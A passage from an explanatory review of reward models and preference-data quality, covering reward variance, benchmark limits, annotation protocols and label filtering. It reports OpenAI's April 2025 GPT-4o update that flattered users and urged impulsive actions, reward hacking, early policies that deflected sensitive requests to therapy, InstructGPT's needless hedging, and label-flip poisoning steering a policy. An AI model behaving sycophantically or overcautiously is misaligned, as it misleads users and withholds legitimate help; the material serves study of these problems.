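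Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the strength of the signal directly. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy. It is half the average squared difference between two such scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, regardless of how far apart their scores are. It could rank every pair correctly and still give all the policy's likely responses nearly the same score, which would leave the gradient close to zero. "What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the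 reward over the policy's responses. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this lower bound.

To test the theory, the team trained five reward models on labels from a gold model. They varied how many of the pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and how many came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses written by other models. A sixth reward model ranked everything exactly as the gold model did, but its scores were compressed. The table shows four of the six, with all scores normalized to the same scale.

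| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold model's scores, which had a variance of only 0.256.

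After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. There were only six reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. True reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models, and reward hacking could make it fall.

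Razin's team didn't add label noise, but flipped labels probably lower reward variance because they shrink the reward model's margins. Nobody has yet shown how much of the damage to a policy comes from lower variance and how much comes from the policy exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Why accuracy tests miss the damage

In Razin's table, the third reward model is more accurate than the first on UltraFeedback responses, which other models wrote, by 76% to 63%. A developer who tested only on those responses would choose the third, but it is the least accurate of the four on the responses that the policy writes. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

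The right reward model also depends on the policy being trained. In an experiment with four public reward models that scored from 65 to 91 on RewardBench, different ones worked best for different policies. Training with the lowest-scoring one, which had the highest reward variance, raised its own reward the most, but much of that gain didn't carry over to the true reward.

High scores on RewardBench don't predict high scores on other tests of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. A 70-billion-parameter model that scored 95.1 on RewardBench did worse on three of six other tests than the paper's own 0.6-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.2 on RewardBench.

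Similar training data may be part of the reason. Of the 20 best models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or used very similar data, so they may have become good at the same things. In several other studies, RewardBench scores had a weak or even negative correlation with the quality of policies trained with the reward models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

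According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update changed memory and how recent the data were, among other changes, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings can favor more agreeable responses.

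Changes that look harmless separately could have this effect when combined. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below a candid one on the main reward and 1.5 points above it on user ratings. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the candid reply still scores 0.25 points higher overall. At 45%, the flattering reply scores about 0.13 points higher, and training will make it more common. The actual weights aren't public.

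OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users approve of flattery, their approval raises both the reward during training and the scores in the later trial, so the trial can't expose the problem.

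OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who rates encouraging advice right after reading it can't yet know how the advice will turn out.

The case leaves the effect of thumbs ratings uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each of the changes may have contributed. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. It didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings, which would be the obvious way to measure their effect. The company still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

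### Which wrong labels do the most harm

Wrong labels should do the most harm when they all favor the same feature. For example, the longer response might be better in exactly half of 10,000 pairs. If 1,000 labels flip at random, the longer response still wins about half the pairs, and the reward model learns no preference for length. If all 1,000 flips favor the longer response, it wins 60% of the pairs, and the best-fitting reward margin in its favor is 0.41. The policy can then earn that reward on any prompt by writing more.

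Most of the evidence on how flawed data affects a trained policy comes from reward models. Movva and colleagues raised a reward model's safety accuracy by 37 points by reversing at most 1,000 labels about refusals. Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that randomly flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 2 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, but the gap between the two effects is very large.

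The closest evidence on how one-sided errors affect policies comes from Xu and colleagues, who concentrated their label flips on pairs with certain features. As the flips increased, the responses of policies trained with DPO quickly got worse. This is compatible with the finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that the kind of noise made no difference. At noise rates below 50%, all three kinds they tested leave the better response with more than half the labels on average, while concentrated flips can give the worse response most of the labels on some pairs. An experiment that trains policies on equal numbers of random and one-sided errors is still missing.

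An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do still more damage per flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work in which flipping the labels of a small, strategically chosen subset of pairs steered a policy toward a target. Accidental errors are unlikely to fall on such damaging pairs, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of errors in an ordinary dataset.

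The harm from wrong labels on near-ties is the least certain. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that noise concentrated on near-ties hurt as much as the same amount of random noise, though in theory it should do little harm, since either response is acceptable. The noise may have hurt this much because they used DPO, which handles near-ties badly even without it.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues also trained reward models on three overlapping halves of HH-RLHF, then trained a policy with each reward model. The halves contained the pairs with the lowest loss during training, the highest loss, and the most variable loss. The most variable half included many pairs whose responses people find hard to tell apart. The table shows each policy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

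| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | +19 | +47 |
| All pairs | +7 | +20 |
| Highest loss | −10 | +14 |
| Most variable loss | −22 | +5 |

The pairs with the most variable loss produced the worst policy on both tasks, worse even than the pairs whose labels repeatedly differed from the reward model's predictions. However, a reward model trained mainly on hard-to-judge pairs has few clear examples to learn from, whether or not the labels are wrong. The result shows that such pairs can't replace clear ones, but not how much a few wrong labels on near-ties would harm the policy when the dataset also has plenty of clear pairs.

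## Quality control while the data are collected

Developers can address label quality before noise-tolerant training, when they decide who labels, what the instructions say, how many people judge each pair and which answers to throw away. Few of these decisions are based on experiments. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a reason: preference data often have no correct labels to check against, and it is hard to measure how label quality affects the trained model.

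### Early projects, 2021 to 2023

The first large projects are now mostly of historical interest because their annotators compared outputs from much weaker models, but those projects tried most of the methods still in use.

For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. The researchers gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every contractor. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other had a preference. A hundred shared comparisons are enough to spot somebody who is guessing, but they estimate one person's agreement rate only to within about 9 percentage points.

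For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested how often candidate contractors agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both. They also scored the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Choosing people for their agreement with the researchers partly means choosing people who share their tastes, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

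*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers largely used their own idea of what was helpful or harmful, and the researchers did not filter them by the quality of their labels. Instead, the team looked at the 20 or so people who had produced about 80% of the data and selected workers who wrote sophisticated, varied conversations, guessing that good writers are good judges. The team hoped that diverse data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully validated dataset.

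The crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.26 if each side of the comparison won equally often. The researchers suspected that the roughly 320 test comparisons were unrepresentative. They had not expected workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and rated how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Like Anthropic, Meta gave separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, but it also trained a separate reward model for each, because it can be hard for a single model to do well on both. In the safety data, annotators also marked whether each response was safe. Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response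 to a safe one. In 35% of the remaining safety pairs, both responses were unsafe.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared each annotator with GPT-4 and dropped one who agreed with it only about half the time. This rule is fairly safe because random answers would agree about as often. A much higher cutoff would start to remove people whose tastes differ from GPT-4's.

### Later projects

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used a similar four-grade scale for Llama 3 but trained only on pairs with the two strongest grades, "significantly better" and "better". Results from Llama 2 suggest why. Its safety reward model matched 94% of the labels on safety pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better, but 76%, 66% and 55% at the three weaker grades. Some of the weak labels must be close to random. But dropping them all also removes the near-ties, which can teach a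 reward model that a feature doesn't matter.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have the strictest rules for combining labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair independently, choosing among three strengths of preference for either response, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models.

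The team then applied the same steps as for HelpSteer2-Preference, the set of direct comparisons that NVIDIA added to HelpSteer2:

1. Remove the pair if any annotator thought neither response was valid.
2. Keep the three grades that agree most, and discard any others.
3. Remove the pair if those three grades are more than two points apart, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number. Pairs that round to zero stay in the public dataset, but the team doesn't train reward models on them.

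Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) discarded even more for *Omni-Reward*. Their data cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and each pair comes with a written criterion by which annotators judge which response is better. Three PhD students, all co-authors of the paper, labeled every pair. The team removed 38% of the samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because the three could not agree, and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701.

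These figures describe a test set of 3,725 pairs, not the data used to train the Omni-Reward models. The training data combine 248,000 pairs from existing datasets with 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o wrote the criterion and the label. Three smaller models checked that each label was consistent with its criterion.

Releases from 2026 vary just as much. For *Reward Lightning*, a video reward model, five professionals rated each video, and the researchers repeated the process until agreement stopped changing. They also hid check items among the pairs, 5% of the total, and discarded all data from anyone who failed them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other abnormal behavior.

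*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) kept only examples on which experts reached satisfactory agreement. Many of its pairs consist of a chosen response that an expert wrote or approved and a rejected response from a model. When experts write the chosen responses, a reward model could learn to recognize human writing instead of the quality the experts cared about. The pairs in which both responses came from a model don't have this problem.

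| Project | Annotators | Labels per pair | Scale | Agreement | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | Mostly 1 | Ranking of 4–9 responses | 72.6% | Prompts with an unclear task |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 (history) | Crowdworkers chosen for their writing | 1 | Several strengths | 63% with researchers | Weakest preferences |
| Llama 2, 2023 (history) | People who wrote their own prompts | 1 | 4 grades | – | Unsafe response preferred to a safe one |
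| Llama 3, 2024 | As for Llama 2, with regular feedback | 1 | 4 grades | – | The 2 weaker grades |
| MultiPref, 2024 | 2 crowdworkers and 2 experts | 4 | Tie, slight or significant | Weighted kappa 0.27 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | – | 3–5, closest 3 kept | 3 grades each way | Weighted kappa 0.88, after filtering | Large disagreements |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 people, including specialists | 3–5, closest 3 kept | 3 grades each way | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering | Large disagreements |
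| Omni-Reward's test set, 2025 | 3 PhD students | 3 | Better, worse or equal | Alpha 0.70 | 38% of samples |
| *Reward Lightning*, 2026 | 5 video professionals | 5 | 3-point ratings of three qualities | "Substantial" kappa | Pairs with no acceptable video |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | 87 people judging answers to their own questions | 1 | 5 points | 68% with themselves, 3 days later | 16% of judgments |

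### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer's kappas are much higher than MultiPref's, but most of the difference could come from the filter. Suppose five annotators each pick one of HelpSteer's six grades at random. At least three of them will favor the same response, and their grades can be at most two points apart, so step 3 cannot remove the pair. If we keep the closest three grades from many such pairs, the weighted kappa is about 0.89, the same as for the real annotators.

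When each pair has only three random annotators, there is nothing to choose from in step 2, but step 3 then removes 72% of the pairs. The remaining pairs have a kappa of about 0.83.

NVIDIA's annotators were certainly not guessing, since reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, about ten points above the best earlier result the paper reports. But we can't judge how good the annotators were from a kappa calculated after this kind of filtering. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing the filter, alongside strict recruitment, among the reasons for the high agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of only 0.389 for the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Those scores were for single responses, so the two kappas aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

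The filter also removes disagreement about which response is better from the training data. If the three remaining grades favor different responses, they can only be a mix of −1 and 1, which averages to 1/3 or −1/3 and rounds to zero. NVIDIA doesn't train on pairs that round to zero, so in every pair it uses, the three remaining grades favor the same response, and a pair on which five people split three to two can look unanimous.

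### Screening, training and pay

Requiring a relevant degree or work experience seems sensible for technical questions, but there is little direct evidence about screening in general. The closest thing to a test is the finding, mentioned earlier, that OpenAI's unscreened contractors agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. But Ouyang and colleagues hired the unscreened group to see whether the model would also appeal to new people, not to evaluate the screening. The screening was also meant to find people who were sensitive to harmful content, which agreement doesn't measure.

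Training annotators has a similar problem. For the first HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA gave annotators a course and preliminary assignments, and admitted only those who passed. People who take the same course will probably agree more, if only because they have learned the same conventions. Testing whether their judgment improved would require comparing trained and untrained annotators on pairs whose right answer is known.

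Vendors may also unintentionally teach their annotators grading habits. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and code questions, who most often graded one response "better" than the other. Translated supplied the annotators for multilingual questions, and their combined grades clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If the first explanation is right, a rule like Llama 3's, which keeps only the stronger grades, would discard far more pairs from one vendor than from the other.

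Pay matters because developers can't see how carefully an annotator reads. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as a problem of contract design, in which an annotator chooses how much effort to make and bears the burden of that effort, while the company observes the quality only indirectly. Anthropic's researchers found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

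### An experiment on instructions and tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the best evidence on collection methods. The experiment started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on a set of benchmarks. Annotators then checked additional pairs from public datasets under three conditions, and the researchers trained a new reward model with the pairs from each condition.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
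|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines, language models and code execution | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Language models wrote a separate description and set of guidelines for each pair. These covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a good response should have and how to weigh them. In a check of 500 items, people confirmed the type of task for 96% and the judgment of objectivity for 87%.

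The full protocol added rules for different kinds of task. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other language models, but had to make the decision themselves.

The same people worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between annotators can't explain the result. To stop them from remembering pairs, the team gave them a different set each time, with a similar mix of tasks. Before the experiment, the developers trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points from checking the bare pairs is smaller than that, so it may only reflect a difference between the sets. The descriptions and guidelines added another 0.7 points, just above that range. The last step added 2.1 points, which a difference between the sets is unlikely to fully explain.

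It's less clear what produced the large gain, because the full protocol introduced search, code execution, language models and more detailed rules at once. If the annotators worked through the conditions in order, they also had more practice by the end. The experiment covered only the first of eight rounds of data collection. In another test from the same round, human checking raised the score by 2.3 points instead of 3.2, which gives some idea of how much these results vary.

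The benchmarks also favor labeling with tools, because several of them test whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer. About 75% of the pairs in Skywork's data had an objectively better response. A protocol for checking facts should help most when one response is objectively better. When annotators without language-model tools relabeled some of the verified data, they matched the existing labels on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. Language models working with human guidance matched 87% and 77%. The second method had an advantage because the existing labels came from people who had used such tools. That advantage should apply to both kinds of pair, but nearly all of the difference between the methods is in the objective ones.

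All this supports the earlier conclusion about pairs that need checking, and it casts some doubt on HelpSteer3's ban on annotators using language models. The ban is meant to stop annotators from asking a chatbot which response is better and copying its choice, as they otherwise may. Skywork's rule is meant to prevent that too. It lets annotators use models to check facts but requires them to make the final choice themselves, although a developer can't easily tell whether they do.

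### What guidelines do to the labels

Detailed guidelines are the easiest way to raise agreement between annotators, but they can raise it without making the labels more valid. Suppose 60% of users like code with many comments and 40% find them distracting. Two annotators who follow their own taste will agree 52% of the time. If the guidelines tell them to prefer more comments, they will agree every time, but the labels will be wrong for 40% of users.

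The example is close to actual practice. Annotators following HelpSteer3's guidelines consider whether code has enough comments to be readable and follows an established style. Most programmers may well want such code, but high agreement on these pairs would only show that annotators had followed the guidelines.

Omni-Reward's alpha has the same limitation. If the criterion is which image matches the description more closely, annotators can agree on the answer but disagree about which image they like more. The criterion makes the label easier to interpret, as long as nobody later treats the label as an overall preference.

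A guideline can also introduce a bias. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and InstructGPT sometimes answered simple questions by saying that there was no one answer. They suspect that contractors favored responses that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Part of any gap between the reward model and the final judgments would come from this change in instructions.

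HH-RLHF shows how the question workers are asked can leave a gap in the data. In the conversations about harmful requests, Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from it, so that they could push the model as far as possible. As a result, the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to change the person's mind. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help in response to anything remotely sensitive. The researchers advised others to have workers choose the better response instead.

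Skywork's guidelines give annotators fixed criteria for each pair, which makes the labels more consistent, but its developers also acknowledge that the labels may not capture minority preferences.

### Interfaces that break the judgment up

A long answer can contain a dozen factual claims and both good and bad advice, in a style the annotator likes or dislikes. The annotator has to sum up all of this in one choice. An interface could have the annotator judge the parts before choosing.

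For *WebGPT*, OpenAI considered dividing the labeling task into simpler ones, in line with the conventional wisdom that labeling tasks should be quick and repeatable. The researchers did not think they could easily make the tasks much simpler, but they called the approach a promising direction for research.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see reference notes retrieved for the question and score each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the responses. This should make errors harder to overlook, because an annotator who has just marked a response as ungrounded will notice if they then prefer it. The scores also record part of the reason for the choice, which an ordinary preference pair leaves out.

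However, annotators also see the policy's own analysis of what the user wanted. If that analysis is wrong, annotators may accept it and reward responses that make the same mistake. Reference notes from an independent source are safer. A simple test would be to hide the analysis from half the annotators and see how often their choices differ from the other half's.

### Several labels or more pairs

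A developer with a fixed budget can label only a third as many pairs if each pair gets three labels instead of one. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs with at least three labels each, so the same effort would have produced over 120,000 pairs with one label each. Most projects collect one label per pair. Ouyang and colleagues did this for most comparisons because of the cost, and they regretted that it hid where contractors disagreed. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one randomly chosen label per pair from MultiPref to simulate typical RLHF data.

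A simple model shows why single labels are usually more efficient. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer responses with lists. The estimate is uncertain because pairs differ from each other, with variance $V_b$, and because labels on the same pair differ, with average variance $V_w$. If each pair costs $c$ to produce and each label costs $\ell$, a budget $B$ pays for $B/(c+k\ell)$ pairs with $k$ labels each, and the variance of the estimate is

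$$\frac{c+k\ell}{B}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{k}\right)$$

This is smallest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\ell}\cdot\frac{V_w}{V_b}}$$

rounded to a whole number of at least 1. Extra labels reduce only the second kind of variance, while extra pairs reduce both.

If each annotator picks the more popular response 84% of the time, as before, and lists are on the popular side in half the pairs, then $V_w = 0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.134$ and $V_b = 0.34^2 = 0.116$. If pairs cost nothing to produce, one label per pair is best, and three labels per pair would require almost twice the budget for the same precision. Three labels are best only when producing a pair costs more than about five times as much as labeling it once. That could happen if experts write the prompts, but it's unlikely if the prompts come from a public dataset and models write the responses, especially since each additional annotator has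 to read the whole conversation.

A reward model learns many features at once, so this is only a rough guide, and it leaves out any bias that annotators share.

Skywork's developers trained the same kind of reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2 across seven benchmarks, while the one trained on 100,000 Arena votes averaged 61.7. But the Arena model scored higher, 69.4 to 65.5, on the benchmark made from other Arena votes. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators as well as in labels per pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels per pair. It mainly confirms that reward models are best at predicting the kind of judgment they were trained on.

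For pairs that need fact-checking, another option is to pay one person to look up the answer. If people who don't check the facts pick the correct answer 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%, even if their errors are independent. One person who looks up the answer can easily beat that. Skywork's annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents, so one careful label may cost as much as several quick ones and still be a better use of the money.

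Developers should consider paying for several labels per pair in the test data, where wrong labels distort the measured accuracy. If 16% of single labels are wrong, taking the majority of three independent labels reduces the error rate to 7%. Developers also need several labels on some pairs to measure disagreement. With 50,000 labels, they could label 45,000 pairs once and another 1,000 randomly chosen pairs five times each. They should calculate agreement on those 1,000 pairs before removing any data.

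## Filtering and relabelling after collection

Many developers of reward models download public datasets instead of hiring annotators. The labels in these datasets come from strangers or from language models, so the developers must decide whether to keep each label, reverse it or discard the pair. They usually use another reward model or a language model to do this, and the result depends on how well that model judges the pairs.

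### When to remove a pair and when to reverse it

Suppose a share $a$ of the labels is correct, the judge picks the better response with probability $b$, and the two make their errors independently. If developers keep only the pairs on which label and judge agree, the share of correct labels becomes

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

Keeping only the pairs where the judge agrees with the label raises the share of correct labels whenever the judge does better than chance. If 84% of the labels are correct and the judge is right 70% of the time, the share rises to 92%. But the filter discards 36% of the pairs, and 69% of the discarded labels were correct.

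Reversing labels is riskier. If developers reverse every label that the judge contradicts, all the labels match the judge's choices, so the share of correct labels is $b$. In this example it would fall from 84% to 70%. Removal can therefore work with a mediocre judge if there are plenty of pairs to spare, but reversal improves the labels only if the judge is more accurate than the original labels. Both methods work less well if the judge has learned the same errors as the labels.

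### How Skywork cut 40 million pairs to 26 million

The largest documented effort is the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which its developers published in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. After removing duplicates and pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts, the team ran a first stage with human annotators:

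1. People verify a set of pairs under the protocol described in the previous section. These form the gold set. Language models label a separate silver set.
2. A reward model trains on the silver set, and the gold set tests it.
3. For each gold pair, a search finds similar pairs in the unverified pool. If the reward model ranked the gold pair wrongly, the search returns eight. If the model gave the correct response a probability $p$ above one half, it returns $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 95%.
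4. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each model answers repeatedly, and the pipeline combines the answers first within each model and then across models.
5. The new labels join the silver set, people add more gold pairs, and the cycle starts again.

This stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators together judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 human judgments, or one for every 400 pairs in the pool.

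The second stage used no new human labels and applied two checks to the tens of millions of remaining pairs. In one check, a pair passed if the best reward model from the first stage scored its chosen response higher than its rejected one. Language models relabeled the rest with the help of similar gold pairs. The other check used a second, "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. A pair passed if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the language models or the first reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without relabeling.

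The team trained its main reward models on the 26 million pairs that remained. The best of these, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6.

### What each part contributed

To find out where the gains came from, the developers used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on the data accumulated after each round, with and without checking. They also repeated the filtering with language models and a reward model but no human guidance.

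| Training data | Starting set | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

In the second stage, adding 12 million unchecked pairs made the reward model no better than the one trained on the starting set. Random errors can't easily explain this, because even if 30% of the labels had flipped at random, 12 million pairs should be as useful as about 2 million clean ones by the earlier calculation. More likely, the new pairs largely duplicated the information in the old ones, or their labels shared biases that more data couldn't average out. Similarly, a reward model trained on almost all the popular public datasets combined averaged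 68.9, slightly less than the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

A separate test in the first round compared ways of checking the same new pairs. Plain language-model labels improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while human checking produced the 2.3-point gain mentioned earlier. Showing the language models similar gold pairs gave a modest gain of 0.9 points over plain language-model labels, and it takes almost no extra work once the gold set exists.

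When people had guided the filter, reversed pairs raised the score by 2 to 5 points in every round. Without human guidance, they lowered it in seven of the nine comparisons, as the calculation above predicts if the unguided judge was not accurate enough. The developers also measured accuracy directly by asking people which response was better in random samples of the pairs each filter would keep or reverse.

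| Filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Two older Skywork reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models together | 86% | 92% |

When the older 8-billion-parameter model reversed a label, people preferred the original 43% of the time, so its reversals were not much better than chance. The two new models together made this mistake only 8% of the time.

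Reinforcement learning with the new reward models also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 34.4 after it with the older 27-billion-parameter reward model, and 40.9 after it with the new 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0, 49.0 and 52.3 in the same order. The older reward models were trained on a much smaller dataset, so this comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of more data.

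### Filtering with ready-made reward models

Most developers can't pay for nine months of annotation, so they filter with someone else's reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (November 2025) did this in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, an audit of five public DPO datasets. They scored every response with FsfairX, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, a set of code pairs in which the rejected response often has obvious errors.

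The audit doesn't show that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong, because FsfairX makes mistakes too. If 16% of the labels were wrong and FsfairX were right 80% to 90% of the time, it would disagree with the labels on 23% to 30% of pairs. FsfairX may well be less accurate than that on matters of taste, since it matched only 63% of the votes in a test built from Chatbot Arena.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller mixture called UltraMix. A pair had to meet several conditions:

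- A language model rated the prompt "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy".
- FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or above the 80th for the code dataset, which would otherwise have supplied too many pairs.

After filtering several existing preference datasets and removing duplicates, the UltraMix team had 170,000 pairs. Policies trained on these pairs were good at avoiding common misconceptions but fell behind on code and on following instructions. The team then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, plus 3,000 pairs with prompts asking for information or reasoning, chosen under looser rules for prompt quality. The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Across 14 benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.0 when trained on UltraMix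 and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 62.1 and 59.6. UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from checking the labels. Removing only the pairs whose labels FsfairX contradicted improved all five datasets for both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But a mixture of the five datasets filtered only by reward scored about 2 points lower than unfiltered TuluDPO, perhaps because it included more pairs from the weaker datasets. The reported share of mathematics and code fell after the step that was supposed to add such pairs, so the published recipe may not fully describe the data.

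#### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the resulting models' responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The most consistent method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one.

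| Average reward of the policy's responses | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six models vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six models vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts with diverse topics | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

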